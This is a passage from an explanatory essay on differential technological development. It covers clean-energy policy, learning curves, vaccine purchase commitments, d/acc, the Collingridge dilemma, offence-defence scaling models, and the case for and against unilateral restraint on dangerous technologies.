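With the subsidy in place, all the researchers move to clean technology, which improves by 2% a year while dirty technology stands still. Clean technology catches up after 35 years, and the government can then stop paying. If the government waits ten years first, dirty technology pulls further ahead and catching up takes 45 years. Waiting therefore adds ten years of subsidy as well as ten years of pollution.

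Temporary support is enough only if the two inputs substitute well for each other. With α at one third, ε must be at least 1.5. Below that, researchers still move to the clean field, but their progress makes the economy richer, so people keep buying more of the dirty input too. If the inputs are complements, so that using more of one requires more of the other, only an end to economic growth prevents disaster in the model.

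In *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022) cite estimates of 2 to 3 for clean and dirty energy in general, and above 3 for electricity. These are well above the threshold of 1.5. But the threshold rises to 2.5 in a version of the model where pollution comes from running the machines, and the general estimates fall on both sides of that. The optimistic result is therefore more likely to hold for electricity than for energy as a whole.

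The best policy in the model both taxes pollution and pays for clean research. An inventor who improves solar panels today makes later improvements possible but earns nothing from most of them. This matters more for clean technology because most of its sales are still to come. In one example, a government that relied on a carbon tax alone would have to start with a tax 40 times as high as one that also funded clean research.

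The estimated cost of a ten-year delay ranges from 0.04% to 8.5% of consumption, depending on ε and on how much the government cares about future generations. The model assumes that every researcher who takes up solar power gives up coal. If subsidies attract new people instead, clean research grows without slowing dirty research.

### Fuel prices and car patents

Carmakers are a good test of the theory because they sell in different countries. When petrol becomes more expensive in Germany, a company that sells mostly to Germans has more reason to develop electric cars than one that sells mostly to Americans. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used patents from 80 countries to check whether companies responded this way.

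They calculated a separate fuel price for each company by averaging prices across countries, weighting each country by its share of the company's earlier patents. Companies mostly patent where they sell, so the patents stand in for sales. Because the fuel price differed between companies in the same year, they could separate its effect from the effects of worldwide events such as recessions. Earlier studies often could not do this because they had only one national energy price for every inventor.

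According to Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, a company that faced a 10% higher fuel price filed about 10% more patents for clean vehicles (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and about 5% fewer for combustion engines. It also filed about 3% more "grey" patents, which are for making combustion engines more efficient. Companies with more clean patents in the past also filed more new ones, as the model predicts.

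This is strong evidence that prices change what companies try to invent, but weaker evidence about taxes alone, because governments that tax fuel heavily may also set strict emission standards. Patents also don't measure whether an invention ends up in cars on the road.

### The European carbon market

In 2005 the European Union began making power stations and heavy industry pay for their carbon emissions. To limit paperwork, it covered only large plants, such as steelworks that can make more than 2.5 tonnes an hour. A big company with several small plants could therefore be exempt, while a similar company with one large plant had to pay. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre used this difference in coverage in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016). They matched regulated companies with unregulated ones in the same country and industry with similar patenting records,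 and compared how the two groups changed after 2005.

Regulated companies in the matched sample filed about 30% more low-carbon patents than they otherwise would have, according to Dechezleprêtre and Hémous. For all regulated companies, *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* reports an increase of at most 10%. The matched sample excludes companies with no close unregulated counterpart, which probably explains much of the difference. Patenting of other technologies didn't fall, which counts against the assumption that clean research always displaces something else.

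The carbon market raised low-carbon patenting across Europe by only about 1%, because most of the companies that file such patents did not have to pay for their emissions. The price was also very low for much of the period and fell almost to zero in 2007. The study shows that a carbon price can redirect invention, but that a low price applied to only a few companies has little effect.

Researchers have tested the effects of research subsidies less rigorously than those of prices. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite a review that found rigorous statistics in only 42 of 1,700 papers on public funding for innovation. In one of the better studies, Sabrina Howell compared small companies whose grant applications to the US Department of Energy scored just above and just below the cut-off. She found that grants increased clean patents but made no measurable difference to coal and gas technology.

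### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a pattern that later researchers found in many other industries. Each time the total number of aeroplanes ever built doubled, the cost of the next one fell by about the same percentage. Wright's law is

cost = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b),

where Q is total production so far, and C₀ is the cost when total production was Q₀. If each doubling saves 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Ten doublings multiply total production by 1,024 and cut the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of what it was.

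The early doublings of cumulative production cost the least. Each doubling requires twice as many units as the one before, at 80% of the price, so it costs 1.6 times as much.

| Doublings so far | Cost of the next unit | Share of the spending on all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 51% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 8.7% |
| 8 | 17% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% |

Someone who pays for the first five doublings cuts the cost by two thirds for less than a tenth of the total bill. By then the product may be cheap enough for ordinary customers to pay for the rest. This is why a small group of buyers, or one enthusiastic country, can affect a new technology much more than an old one.

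### Solar power

In 1976 a solar panel cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 2019 dollars, and the world had installed about a third of a megawatt. By the end of 2024 it had installed about 2.2 million megawatts, which is roughly 23 doublings. If each doubling had cut the price by 20%, panels would have cost about 60 cents a watt. Chinese factories sold them for around ten cents in 2025. The factories had built far more production capacity than they needed and were often selling at a loss, so the price had fallen further than the cost of making panels.

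The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90% less than in 2010. That figure excludes the cost of storing power for the night. Renewables supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, and solar only about 7%, so Drago overstates the renewable share in writing that it is now close to half.

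Some of the early doublings needed no environmental policy. Satellites and offshore platforms used solar panels because nothing else worked as well. Most of the later doublings came from government purchases and subsidies. The United States ordered panels in bulk from the mid-1970s, and Japan began subsidising rooftop systems in 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what households paid for electricity. Germany installed over 40% of the world's new panels in 2010. China's local governments supported panel factories with cheap land and loans, and China later became the largest buyer of panels too.

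Support aimed specifically at solar power seems to have encouraged invention in that field. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe evidence that general requirements to use renewable energy mainly encouraged inventors to work on wind power, which was already close to competing with fossil fuels. Guaranteed prices for solar power, by contrast, raised the number of solar patents.

Wright's law alone can't show how much of the fall in price these policies caused. Suppose scientific progress cuts a product's cost by 20% every two years, however many units factories make, and production happens to double every two years. The graph will fit Wright's law perfectly, although production has done nothing to reduce the cost. Falling prices can also increase production, because people buy more panels when they are cheap.

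François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer (2022) studied American military production in the Second World War. They chose this case because the army ordered tanks and aircraft to fight the war, whatever the price. They attributed roughly half the fall in costs to growing experience and the rest to progress that would have happened anyway. If the same split holds for a product whose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, production accounts for only about 11 percentage points of that fall. Ten doublings would then cut the cost to about 33% of its starting level, instead of 11%.

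Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) broke down the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012 into technical causes, such as more efficient cells and larger factories. They linked about 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, mainly because a larger market led companies to do more research and build bigger plants. Experience gained in production mattered less. These estimates don't show what would have happened without the policies, but they strongly suggest that solar power would be much more expensive today. Governments probably brought cheap panels forward by many years.

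### Paying for vaccines in advance

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or that factories can't yet make in large enough amounts. It addresses a vaccine company's fear that customers will be too poor to pay or will force the price down.

Suppose a vaccine costs $500 million to develop and has a one in four chance of working. The company needs to earn $2 billion from a success to break even. If it expects only $800 million from ordinary sales, it won't start. If donors promise another $1.2 billion for a working vaccine, it will. The promise costs the donors $300 million on average, because they pay only if the vaccine works. But if the company would have gone ahead anyway, any payment is just a gift to the company.

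In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. From 2009, manufacturers could apply for a share if they agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. Donors added $3.50 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the supply. Pfizer and GSK signed up first, and the Serum Institute of India joined in 2020 with a vaccine costing $2 a dose.

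The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder (2020) report that more than 150 million children received these vaccines, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The three had helped design the scheme, so they were not neutral. Médecins Sans Frontières and other critics objected that Pfizer and GSK had nearly finished their vaccines before the scheme began and didn't need such generous rewards.

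The critics are right that the promise contributed little to the invention of the first two vaccines, but it may have led the companies to build larger factories. Kremer and his colleagues compared the scheme with the rollout of rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment, and found that pneumococcal vaccines reached poor countries about five years faster relative to the rest of the world. This compares only two diseases, and donors may have had other reasons to push one vaccine harder. A better test of whether such promises lead to new vaccines would be a disease for which nobody is close to having one.

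In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of its Covid-19 vaccine if regulators authorised it. The government also funded Moderna's research, ordered doses of its vaccine, and helped several companies build production lines before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

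Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from Covid in their first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated about 2.5 million over four years, assuming that the virus was less deadly and the vaccines less protective. Both figures measure the effect of the vaccines, not of the promises to buy them. Pfizer turned down American research money and said it would have developed a vaccine regardless, although its German partner BioNTech took public funds. The orders probably helped most by getting factories ready early, which mattered because thousands of people were dying every day.

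Advance promises to buy vaccines also determined who got them first, because rich countries had used them to reserve most of the early doses. COVAX, the scheme meant to supply everyone else, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered about half that. A promise to buy speeds up protection for the buyer, but not for people who can't afford to make one, unless the contract covers them too.

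### Defensive acceleration

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a wider programme of this kind in his essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. He calls this d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defence, but also for decentralisation, democracy and differential development. He was responding partly to "effective accelerationists", who want to speed up technology in general and leave the results to markets.

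Buterin's examples of protective technologies include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, secure computer hardware, and tools that help people check claims online. He also favours small solar installations, since a town with its own power is harder to cut off. Defences that anyone can use don't need a powerful central authority. Buterin distrusts bans that rely on one, because it could become a danger itself.

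Sandberg traces the idea to the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi, who taught besieged Chinese cities how to defend themselves well over two thousand years ago, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical. He adds that teaching siege defence is unlikely to abolish war.

Sandberg also borrows three conditions under which a technological fix tends to work: it acts directly on the cause of the problem, people can agree on whether it has worked, and it improves on an existing technology. Indoor air filters meet all three. Online fact-checking tools fit the conditions much less well, because people who disagree about the facts will also disagree about whether the tools are helping.

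The most serious objection to d/acc is that some attacks may have no good defence. Better shelters would not save cities if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, as Bostrom imagines in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In less extreme cases, defenders may still win in the long run. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue that extra investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, better tools for finding software flaws help attackers as long as many flaws remain, but help defenders once they can find and fix nearly all of them.

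Even where a good defence is possible, it may come too late. Buterin accepted in January 2025 that if extremely capable AI arrives within a few years, speeding up defences won't be enough, and people will also have to slow the danger. He suggested making companies legally liable for harm and, as a last resort, giving international bodies a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. These proposals go well beyond decentralised defence. They suggest that d/acc works best alongside restraint, and that its supporters need to address who would enforce that restraint.

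### When the harmful technology stays

A cheap substitute doesn't necessarily replace the harmful technology. World coal use reached a record of about 8.8 billion tonnes in 2024, although solar power had never been cheaper. Demand for electricity was growing, and much of the new solar power met that growth instead of replacing coal.

Old equipment is also hard to displace. Suppose electricity costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour from a new solar farm and 7 cents from a new coal plant. Nobody will build the coal plant. But the owner of an existing one has already paid for it and may need only 3 cents for fuel and wages, so the plant keeps running. A carbon tax of a little over 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would close it. Subsidies for solar power prevent new coal plants much more easily than they close old ones.

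In a global study, Bolton, Kacperczyk and Wiedemann (2023) found that green patents did not predict lower emissions one, three or five years later, either for the companies that filed them or for others in the same industry. The patents did predict higher indirect emissions in related industries. The companies that polluted most did less green research and more research on fossil fuel technology.

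This is a useful warning against counting patents as progress, but five years may be too soon to judge. *The economic benefits of early green innovation*, an OECD working paper, found that carmakers with patents for electric and hybrid cars gained market share when fuel prices rose, but only seven to eight years after building up those patents.

A partial substitute can even delay a better one. Natural gas produces much less carbon dioxide than coal, and the American shale gas boom reduced emissions at first. But it also made research on fossil fuel plants more profitable, and from 2011 the number of green patents in electricity fell relative to fossil fuel patents. In Dechezleprêtre and Hémous's model of the American power industry, this shift in research eventually causes the boom to increase emissions. They conclude that countries should support clean research more strongly when gas gets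 cheaper, not that they should keep burning coal.

### When protection makes people bolder

People may take more risks when they feel safer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved no lives overall, because protected drivers drove less carefully and killed more pedestrians. Most later research contradicts this. For example, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant evidence that belts made drivers more reckless.

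The reaction has to be large to cancel the benefit. If an airbag cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 30%, drivers would have to crash 43% more often to end up no safer. But the airbag doesn't protect pedestrians, so any increase in crashes makes them worse off.

Governments can react like this too. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous summarise a model by Daron Acemoglu and Will Rafey of what happens when geoengineering improves. If a government will be able to cool the planet cheaply, companies expect it to set lower carbon taxes in future. They therefore do less clean research now, and emissions can rise before anyone has used the new technology. In the model, this happens because the government can't commit to keeping the tax.

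## Deciding which technologies to slow and which to speed up

Anyone who wants to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones has to work out which are which, often before anyone has used them. A funder who confuses the two will either help build a weapon or delay a defence people need.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, changing it is slow and expensive. Biologists have so far largely avoided this dilemma with mirror life.

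CFCs fit this well. Nobody in 1928 knew they would damage the ozone layer, and by 1974 whole industries relied on them. Leaded petrol fits only the half about power, since doctors knew from the start that lead was poisonous.

The law professor Edward Parson (2016) points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that rich democracies have limited many environmental and safety risks since the 1970s. He therefore rejects a literal reading of the dilemma, which would mean that nobody can ever control a technology's harms. He finds that the dilemma's two problems vary a lot from case to case.

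| Kind of risk | Can people foresee the harm? | Can they control it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar kind of harm | Mostly | Usually, after a delay | Exhaust fumes from a new engine |
| Rare disaster in a complex system | Poorly | Yes | Nuclear power, airlines |
| Research that might go badly wrong | Very poorly | Yes | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders |
| Newly discovered kind of harm | Not at first | Slowly | CFCs |
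| Harm that depends on how people react | Poorly | With difficulty | Smartphones, geoengineering |
| Loosely defined field | Very poorly | With difficulty | Synthetic biology, AI |

A chemist can predict what exhaust fumes will do to people's lungs without understanding the engine. Nobody can calculate the chance of a reactor meltdown precisely, but few companies run reactors, and regulators can make them install several layers of backup. Smartphones' effects on teenagers are harder to predict than those of exhaust fumes and harder to control than reactors, because they depend on what millions of teenagers do with their phones.

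Parson admits that some of his successes are debatable. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 67% chance that forty years will pass without one, so a clean record doesn't show that the risk was small.

### Three ways round it

Early assessment is meant to supply the missing knowledge. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects in advance, and Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995. Parson thinks such assessments have rarely guided decisions as people hoped, because they shifted to easier questions or became mere paperwork.

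Physicists assessed a more dramatic risk before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven, near New York, in 2000. A few people had worried that its collisions might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. The physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. That is reassuring, but Parson thinks such comparisons put only a weak upper limit on the risk. He leaves open whether the assessment was a sound basis for going ahead or a ceremony before a gamble. He wants future assessments to be more speculative and to cover how people might want to use a technology as well as its physical effects.

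Collingridge relied less on prediction. He wanted people to choose technologies that they could correct or abandon cheaply, and to keep alternatives available, though he accepted that this flexibility is often expensive. France has taken a similar approach to nuclear waste. A 2006 law requires deep underground disposal to remain reversible for at least 100 years, in case a later generation finds a better solution or a fault in the design.

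Some steps can't be reversed. In 2005 scientists published the full genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and no one can make it secret again.

A third approach is to write rules that change as evidence arrives. Members of the Montreal Protocol did this when they turned a 50% cut in CFCs into a ban. Drug regulators do it routinely by requiring companies to test a new medicine on a few dozen people before testing it on thousands. Regulators find it harder to tighten a rule once a product is on sale. In 2011 the American drug regulator approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that the manufacturer run another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the manufacturer fought to keep selling the drug, and the regulator did not withdraw approval until 2023.

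It therefore matters whether a rule starts strict or loose. Companies that want to loosen a strict rule have a reason to pay for the research. Under a loose rule, the people harmed by the technology have to find the evidence and the money, and they may not yet know that anything is harming them.

### Nielsen's ambiguous cases

Nielsen has noticed that well-informed people will call the same technology obviously protective or obviously dangerous. He gives five examples.

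- A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack, for instance on submarines. It could destroy another country, but it may also stop anyone from attacking first. Much depends on whether its owner could use the same weapons to start a war.
- A missile shield protects its owner's cities, but could also make the owner more willing to strike first.
- A brain–computer interface, which connects a brain directly to a machine, might help people keep up with advanced AI. It might also give companies and governments a way to influence what people think.
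- Vaccines save lives, but an army could vaccinate its own soldiers and then release the disease. Nielsen still considers vaccines protective overall.
- Geoengineering might limit global warming, but it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the harvests that depend on it.

Whether to slow or speed up brain–computer interfaces depends mostly on choices that people haven't made yet, such as who owns the device and how secure it is. A funder could support only designs that users control, instead of speeding up or slowing down the whole field.

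The effect of a missile shield depends mostly on how many of the rival's missiles would survive a surprise attack. Suppose country B has 500 missiles and country A builds a shield that can stop 60. If B attacks first, 440 missiles get through, so the shield barely helps. But if A attacks first and destroys 90% of B's missiles, B has 50 left and the shield stops them all. A could start a war without fear of retaliation, and B might fire early in a crisis to avoid losing its missiles.

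Now suppose 300 of B's missiles are on submarines that A can't find. Even after a surprise attack, 240 would get past the shield, so A still has no reason to start a war. The shield is then useful mainly against accidental launches and countries with very few missiles, and it probably lowers the risk. The answer also depends on whether decoys can fool the shield and whether B will respond by building more missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union worried enough about shields to restrict them by treaty in 1972, but the United States left the treaty in 2002.

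Whether to slow geoengineering or speed it up depends partly on how small a group could do it alone. In 2019 Bostrom warned about methods that would let individuals change the climate drastically, which is much less of a worry if spraying takes a fleet of special aircraft. The decision also depends on how much rain would fall in India with and without spraying, since a weaker monsoon counts against geoengineering only if the monsoon would be stronger in a world that went on warming. It also matters whether governments would cut emissions less, and whether a war might force someone to stop spraying suddenly, because temperatures would then rise very quickly.

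Climate models and small experiments can help answer the physical questions, but no experiment can show how governments would behave over fifty years. Some of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if campaigners stopped opposing the research.

Nielsen thinks technologies in use today are easier to judge, and he gives fire-resistant building materials as a clear example of a protective one. But even these materials can be hard to judge. For decades manufacturers added the chemical HBCD to insulation foam to make it harder to ignite. It turned out to persist in the environment and build up in animals, and in 2013 governments agreed to phase it out worldwide.

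### A ranking from 2002

In 2002, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should be developed before advanced nanotechnology, partly because it could speed up defences against nanobots. He listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, and argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually. If they had it early, it could advise them on policy and help them deal with other threats, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was if copying human minds onto computers was the safest route to superintelligence. Nanotechnology might then need to come first, because it would make the copying much easier.

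Some invented numbers show what this argument depends on. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Nanotechnology carries a 20% risk, or 5% if superintelligence is already there to help. The chance of surviving both is

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% if superintelligence comes first, and

0.80 × 0.90 = 72% if nanotechnology comes first.

So Bostrom's order is better, unless hurrying to get superintelligence first makes it much more dangerous. If hurrying raises its risk from 10% to 30%, his order gives 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%, and nanotechnology should come first. The ranking flips once the risk from a hurried superintelligence passes about 24%. Even if people have to face a danger eventually, its size can depend on when they face it.

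Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders how much this view depends on what people happen to be talking about. Around 2002, many people worried in public about nanotechnology and fewer about AI, and now it is the other way round. If this shift in attention explains the change in judgement, the change isn't good evidence that today's judgement is wiser. Nielsen himself is coming to think that superintelligence might prove essential for protection, which he finds unsettling.

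Bostrom's list also included surveillance, arguing that it would make rules easier to enforce. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk unless someone designs it very carefully.

### When both sides spend more

Dual use covers any mix of harmful and beneficial uses, not just military and civilian ones. A program that finds security flaws in software can help a company fix them or a thief exploit them. Whether it raises or lowers risk depends on the offence–defence balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

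It seems natural to assume that nothing changes if both sides get the same tool, or if both double their spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this is often wrong. In one of their models, a piece of software has N flaws. Attackers find A of them at random and defenders find and fix D. The number that attackers can still use is, on average,

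A × (1 − D/N).

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides always find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools help the attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defenders after that.

Their model of an invasion follows the same pattern. A border has ten crossing points, each with room for at most 1,000 soldiers from each side. Defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly, and attackers need twice as many soldiers as the defenders at a crossing to break through. If each army has 2,000 soldiers, there are 200 defenders at every crossing. The attackers send 1,000 to each of two crossings and lose 400 at each, so 1,200 get through. If each army has 5,000 soldiers, there are 500 defenders at every crossing and nobody gets through.

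Attackers in both models succeed by finding gaps, which disappear once the defenders can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, which illustrates this but doesn't test it, is the Normandy landings of 1944, when the Allies tricked Germany into spreading its forces along the coast. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany might have guarded every likely beach.

The pattern holds only if defenders can cover every point of attack, and sometimes they can't. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, 2 missiles out of 10 will reach the ship, or 20 out of 100. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors because they would get in each other's way, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides add missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders might do better against swarms of drones, since defending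 drones can hover and coordinate, but they call this far from certain.

The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, whereas programmers add them all the time. Defenders gain the advantage in the long run only if they can find flaws faster than programmers create them. But attackers and defenders who use similar automated tools will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders.

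Giving a flaw-finding tool to defenders first can prevent much of the early harm. If a program has 100 flaws and attackers without the tool find 10 at random, they can use about 5 of them when defenders have found and fixed 50, and about 1 when defenders have fixed 90.

A partial shift towards defence isn't always an improvement, though. In the two-state model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states are best off when defence is much easier than attack, because they can stay safe with few weapons. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be short and small. States are worst off between these extremes, where they spend heavily on weapons and wars are large. The result for very easy attack may hold for conquest, but it fits badly with engineered disease, where easy attack could kill an enormous number of people.

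### Acting on a guess

How sure does a government need to be before it acts? Suppose it is considering a twenty-year policy to slow one technology. If the government has classed the technology correctly, the policy cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. If not, the policy raises the risk by 2 points. At 70% confidence the expected cut is

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 points,

and at 50% confidence it is nothing.

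Slowing a technology also means giving up its benefits. If people value those benefits as much as a 0.5-point cut in risk, the policy is worth 0.3 points at 70% confidence and −0.5 points at 50%. It breaks even at 62.5%.

Now suppose a five-year study would show for certain whether the government was right. It could wait for the result and start the policy only if it was. It could also start now and stop if the study shows it was wrong. If all the effects build up evenly over the twenty years, the three plans compare like this:

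| Plan | Value at 70% confidence | Value at 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Act now and never reconsider | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Act now, and stop if the study says so | 0.86 | 0.44 |

Both plans that use the study do far better than the one that ignores it. The government should start at once and be ready to stop if its confidence is above 62.5%, and wait if it is below that. Real studies are less reliable. If this one is right only 80% of the time, the two better plans are worth about 0.5 and 0.6 at 70% confidence.

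The Collingridge dilemma can reduce the value of both waiting and acting now with the option to stop later. Suppose the technology becomes so entrenched during the wait that the policy would have only half the effect. At 70% confidence, waiting is then worth about 0.26, slightly less than the 0.3 from acting now and never reconsidering. And if officials or companies come to depend on the policy itself, the government may be unable to stop it, in which case acting now is also worth only 0.3.

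According to Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, writers who study the causes of progress often refuse to give such probabilities because too much about the distant future is unknown. But a government may not need an exact figure. If its confidence could be anything from 50% to 80%, acting now and never reconsidering is worth between −0.5 and 0.7, so it might do harm. The two plans that use the study have a positive expected value throughout that range. It is harder to say whether anyone can estimate the 2 points.

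### Understanding before tools

If people are this bad at judging technologies, perhaps they should get better at it before they build more. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), the essayist Brian Tomasik argues that philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation should advance before powerful tools do. He imagines medieval people who developed technology so quickly that they were about to build an AI with general abilities. Their ideas and governments would have improved too, but without the centuries of learning that people have had since. He thinks greater understanding would benefit people with almost any goals, because it lets them find compromises instead of racing each other.

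He is less sure about economic growth, which tends to make countries more peaceful but also speeds up technology. He judges growth by how wise people will be when they reach a given level of technology. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive when the economy has doubled in size. That takes 35 years at 2% growth and about 18 years at 4%. If institutions improve by the same amount every year regardless of growth, they will improve about twice as much before the technology arrives at the slower rate. If they improve only because people get richer, the growth rate makes no difference. The result in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example also depended on assuming that safety improved at its own pace, and nobody has good evidence for either assumption.

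Tomasik sees several weaknesses in his own case for delay. Some technologies spread understanding, as the internet did by making Wikipedia possible. A new cold war might make the world less wise during the delay. And reckless people will develop a technology first if only cautious people stop to think.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, has a more basic objection to slowing technologies down. He argues that most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so people should try to have them safely rather than prevent them. He agrees that technology tends to create risk when its makers pursue goals other than safety, such as speed or power. He also thinks people are poor at foreseeing problems. When X-rays were new, people panicked about men seeing through women's clothes, but nobody worried about burns or cancer. This is a problem for Tomasik, because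 more reflection at the time might only have produced more worry about the wrong danger.

Making a wanted technology safe has worked extremely well for aeroplanes. The first commercial jet, the de Havilland Comet, crashed three times in its first year, and Nielsen points out that rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. The approach works much less well when the harm is slow or falls on somebody else, and Crawford accepts that nobody can learn from an accident that ends civilisation.

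The disagreement is partly about how much people lose by waiting. If the lost benefits in the policy example were worth 2 points instead of 0.5, the government would have to be completely certain just to break even. The loss may be roughly that large for a new kind of antibiotic, but hardly anyone would be worse off without mirror bacteria.

### Who decides

Parson thinks governments will have to act earlier and with less evidence than they are used to. He gives the example of gene-editing kits that cost about $200 and could let thousands of hobbyists design microbes at home. Once the kits are widespread, governments can do little about them. He would give expert bodies more authority, including some power to define the technology they regulate, so that the rules can keep up with it. He admits that this would move power away from elected legislatures, and that affected companies and researchers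 would need some way to appeal.

Experts also face pressure. Parson cites a 1993 study of the management of fisheries and other natural resources by Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters. When nobody knows how many fish can safely be caught, the people who profit from fishing push for the optimistic estimate, and the fishery tends to collapse. Companies can likewise push for optimistic estimates of a new technology's safety.

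Nielsen worries more broadly that the search for protective technologies assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which gives more power to the people who understand it. Many other people experience technology as something that others do to them. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that work which helps attack and defence equally is good for security if responsible countries do it, but rival governments will disagree about which countries can be trusted, since every government thinks it is responsible.

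Nielsen recommends that several independent groups judge each technology and reassess it regularly. He also suggests prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the odds show what they collectively expect. These might work for modest risks but can't work for the largest ones because, as Bostrom noted, nobody could collect their winnings on a bet that humanity will die out.

Better forecasts would help only with disagreements about facts, and Nielsen and Tomasik could agree on every fact about rockets but still disagree about whether to build them. Nielsen counts self-sustaining space colonies as a protective technology because they could survive a disaster on Earth. Tomasik, whose main aim is to reduce suffering, expects space settlement to create a huge amount of it. He probably opposes even disaster shelters, because they make space settlement more likely.

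## Restraint when others may not join

A government or company that correctly judges a technology to be dangerous may still see no point in giving it up alone. If we don't build it, people say, someone else will, and then we'll face the danger without the benefits.

### "Someone else will build it"

The forum post *Differential technological development* quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom imagines a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a field because of what it might eventually lead to. Researchers tell her that this is futile because somebody somewhere will develop any feasible technology. They are surer of this the more powerful the technology is expected to be.

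The argument that restraint is futile because colleagues abroad will do the same work anyway also applies to increases in research funding, since the government could save its money. Bostrom notes that researchers hardly ever use it that way. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he applies the same reasoning to individuals. A scientist whose efforts made no difference to when a discovery arrived would be wasting their time, and should stop for that reason alone.

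Self-interest might explain the double standard. Suppose a technology gives the country that builds it a benefit of 5 and harms each of 20 countries, including the builder, by 1. At most one country builds it, and the harm is the same whichever one does. The builder gains 4 and the world loses 15. A selfish government builds it whatever it expects of the others. A government that cares equally about everyone refrains if there is any chance that nobody else will build it. One that counts its own country's gains and losses twice builds it only if it thinks someone else is more than 69% likely to do so otherwise. So the argument that someone else will build it anyway makes the most difference to people who are mostly but not entirely altruistic, which may be why decent people use it so often.

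Bostrom's main reply is that even if every feasible technology arrives eventually, it still matters when each one arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. Even a month's delay could be important if it shortens a period of vulnerability.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose several equally good laboratories are trying to make the same discovery, and it will take four years on average for one of them to succeed. If one laboratory gives up, how much the discovery is delayed depends on how many others there are.

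| Laboratories at the start | Average delay if one leaves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 years |
| 5 | 1 year |
| 10 | 5.3 months |
| 100 | 15 days |

The delay is shorter if the laboratory's staff go to work for its rivals, and longer if the rivals relied on its published results.

Suppose ten laboratories are pursuing a discovery that would bring a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe until a defence arrives on a fixed date. If one laboratory drops out, the discovery comes 5.3 months later. This cuts the total risk by about 0.44 percentage points but also delays any benefits from the technology. The delay is worthwhile if 1% of the damage from a catastrophe exceeds the technology's yearly benefits. For a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, those benefits would have to be less than $1 trillion a year.

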